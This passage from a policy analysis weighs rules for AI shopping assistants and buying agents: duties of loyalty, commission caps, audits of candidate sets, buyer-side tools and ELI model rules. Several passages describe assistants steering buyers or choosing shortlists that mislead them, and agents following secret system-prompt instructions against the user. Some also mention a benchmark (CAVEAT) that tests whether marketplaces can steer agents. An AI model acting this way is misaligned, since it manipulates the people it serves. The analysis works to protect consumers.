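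A duty of loyalty would be hard to enforce, because a company can sincerely believe that users who stay are satisfied, and an investigator would need the company's test records to show otherwise. Loyalty also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant that ranks products accurately can still lead some users to buy a worse product because of what it shows beside the best one. Guo and colleagues advise regulators to check which products people actually buy, and whether any gains remain after sellers adjust their prices.

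Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commissions on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012. In 2016, a review by the Treasury and the financial regulator concluded that the reforms had improved advice for people with larger sums to invest, but that advice had to become cheaper to provide to the mass market. Shopping assistants cost far less per user than human advisers, so this problem may be smaller for them. But a duty that exposed companies to a lawsuit over every disappointing purchase could still lead some of them to stop recommending products.

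A narrower rule would forbid companies from using a user's likelihood of leaving to choose which prices she sees. The closest provision in the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers personalized prices, not the choice of which prices to show. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it applies only when the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable, and when the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm. A rule for shortlists would have to allow helpful adjustments, such as showing a buyer who needs a printer by tonight only those that can arrive in time.

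### Limits on commissions

A rule requiring equal commissions would reduce steering but not the effect on buyers' beliefs, because the company would still lose its commission whenever a buyer went to a competitor.

A cap would restrain bidding for favourable treatment. In an extension of their model, Boleslavsky and colleagues let the two sellers offer commissions, and the platform then favours whichever offers more. The most a seller would offer to be favoured, if it could otherwise sell without paying any commission, is

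η = m(p_H − p_L) / p_H,

where m is its profit on each sale before commission, and p_H and p_L are its chances of a sale with and without favourable treatment. If it earns $30 a sale and favourable treatment raises its chance from 40% to 60%, it would offer up to $10. It makes $12 on average either way. An algorithm that persuades buyers more effectively raises p_H, so sellers bid more for its help. That is why transparency can raise commissions in the model as well as sales.

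A cap on commissions wouldn't necessarily make products cheaper. In Guo and colleagues' model, sellers pay a share of the price as commission and have no production costs, so commissions reduce their profits without changing the prices they set. Real sellers have costs and would probably pass on part of a commission to buyers.

A complete ban on commissions would remove the incentive to favour sellers that pay more and leave out those that pay nothing. But the company would need another source of income, and ads and subscriptions create incentives of their own. A ban could also end free services that earn their commissions honestly.

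### Audits that include the candidate set

Franck and Peitz point out that buyers and sellers often can't tell whether a product's position reflects its relevance, a payment or the platform's own strategy. An auditor with access to the candidate set could at least see which offers the assistant rejected. This access would improve the buyer's estimate only indirectly, by discouraging companies from choosing lists to mislead her and by making other rules enforceable. For example, a coverage statement is hard to trust if nobody can check how many offers the assistant found.

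A company could respond by searching fewer shops, so that the candidate set already favours it. Auditors would therefore have to search some of the omitted shops themselves. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) notes a related limit of its own simulation, which covers how AI agents choose among visible products but not how the platform first determines which products they can consider.

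The main drawbacks are the storage needed and the loss of privacy. Shopping conversations can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a shortage of money, and the records would have to include what the assistant inferred about the user. Keeping only a random sample would reduce both problems. If an assistant answers 10 million shopping requests a day, keeping one in a thousand would still give 10,000 records a day, far more than the 97 requests per group needed in the earlier audit example. The assistant's lists would stay as useful as before, unless the company became afraid to show lists it couldn't easily justify.

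### Tools on the buyer's side

A buyer could also have her own software check other shops automatically. Unlike disclosure, this can work without changing her beliefs, because it lowers her search cost. In the seven-price example, the short list stops only buyers with a search cost of at least 44 cents. If a tool reduced that cost to 5 cents, she would look further even though the list had misled her about the value of looking. A tool that always queries a second site would help even a buyer who is sure that the assistant has searched everywhere.

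Companies could respond by blocking such tools. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), from a project of the European Law Institute, contains a draft rule that would give consumers a right to use digital assistants to make contracts and stop sellers from designing interfaces that prevent it. The draft covers purchases, so someone who only wants to compare prices would need a similar right of access.

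Access doesn't guarantee that the tool will choose well. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests how AI agents cope when a marketplace's interests conflict with the user's. It excludes false information so that any failures reflect how an agent responds to the order, prominence and timing of true information. It probably understates the pressure on real platforms, where some of the excluded practices persist. A buyer's agent therefore needs protection from steering too, and a tool whose maker earns commissions could repeat the original problem.

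The simplest tool is for buyers to ask the assistant for more, such as a table of options and the cheapest acceptable flight. But asking won't turn up offers the assistant never found, and it helps only buyers who know to ask.

### The case for leaving truthful lists alone

People use assistants because they don't want to read everything, so choosing what to leave out is most of the service. Leaving options out can also improve how people search. Hajaj and colleagues cite earlier work by Elmalech and others in which a program removed some options so that people would follow a search strategy closer to the best one. A rule that treated every omission as suspect would also discourage omissions that help buyers.

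The losses can be tiny. In the seven-price example, a buyer who stops too early loses 9 cents, which is worth just over a minute of her time at the wage used in the original experiment. A long disclosure could take longer than that to read, leaving her worse off. Everyone who sees the notice would also spend time on it, although the short list changes the decisions only of buyers whose search costs fall within a narrow range.

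Competition may provide some protection as well, since an assistant that regularly misses good offers should lose users to a rival.

Business groups object to new rules more generally. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents the digital technology industry, argued in its response to the EU's plans that Europe already has enough rules but enforces them unevenly. It warned that a broad duty of "fairness by design" would be too vague, and that reversing the burden of proof would make companies overly cautious. After the European Commission published its proposal in November 2026, three retail associations asked lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to avoid unnecessary burdens on businesses that comply.

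The argument from competition is the weakest of these because it depends on users comparing assistants and leaving those that omit offers, and the belief effect makes comparison seem pointless. The design a company chooses also may not suit buyers. In Guo and colleagues' model, the combination of AI and products that is most profitable for the platform can leave consumers as a group worse off than without AI.

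Small losses can still add up. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a position paper by the European consumer organization, cites an official estimate that unfair online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, or roughly €18 per resident. That figure covers all unfair online practices and isn't an estimate for shortlists alone. Losses from shortlists should be larger when prices vary more, as they do for insurance or hotel rooms. A rule could apply only to expensive purchases, or only to assistants with very many users.

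The demand for better enforcement supports requiring companies to keep a sample of candidate sets (the options the assistant chose from), because authorities can't enforce the existing law on misleading omissions if nobody recorded what the assistant omitted. The objections are strongest against long default lists and broad duties that companies can't interpret, and much weaker against keeping these records.

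### Which rules suit assistants, and which suit buying agents?

According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), most consumer AI has so far helped users decide and left them to act. Rules that correct buyers' beliefs make sense in that case. They matter less when an agent makes the choice, because the buyer's estimate of the market no longer determines when the search stops.

| Rule | AI shopping assistant | Buying agent |
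|---|---|---|
| Labels on paid products | Useful against steering, but easy to overlook | Little use unless the user reviews each purchase |
| Coverage statement | Suits identical products with different prices | Useful when the user approves a purchase |
| Link to the full list | Helps people who open it | Lets the user check a purchase afterwards |
| Published ranking criteria | Can help or harm buyers who understand them | More useful if the user can change the criteria |
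| Duty of loyalty | Hard to judge, because the user makes the final choice | Suits an agent that acts on the user's behalf |
| Limits on commissions | Reduce steering, but not the incentive to end the search | Matter more, because the agent's choice directly determines the commission |
| Audits of candidate sets | Must also cover the order and wording | Can compare the purchase with the rejected offers |
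| Tools on the buyer's side | Can check other shops without relying on her estimate | Need access to sellers and protection from steering |

A duty of loyalty suits buying agents because the law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies those rules to the system prompt, which users normally can't see. If a company secretly gives an agent instructions that conflict with the user's, the agent may breach that duty even if it completes the purchase the user asked for.

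The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that drafts proposals for legislation, has proposed the most detailed rules for this kind of agent. Its fellows adopted the rules in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), but the rules have no legal force. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes the main provisions. The supplier must let the consumer confirm a purchase or object to it, unless she opts out. The consumer isn't always responsible for a purchase when the agent behaves in a way she could not reasonably have expected. Other articles deal with conflicts of interest.

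That last protection moves part of the risk to sellers. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this is fair, since sellers can't control how a buyer's agent behaves, and suggested that some of the liability rules might discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also thought that some provisions might go too far.

Requiring a buying agent to get the user's approval protects her from purchases she doesn't want, but it also lets the agent influence her beliefs again, because it can choose which rejected offers to show beside the one it proposes. The approval screen, like an assistant's shortlist, therefore needs to state how many offers were found and the price of the most expensive one.
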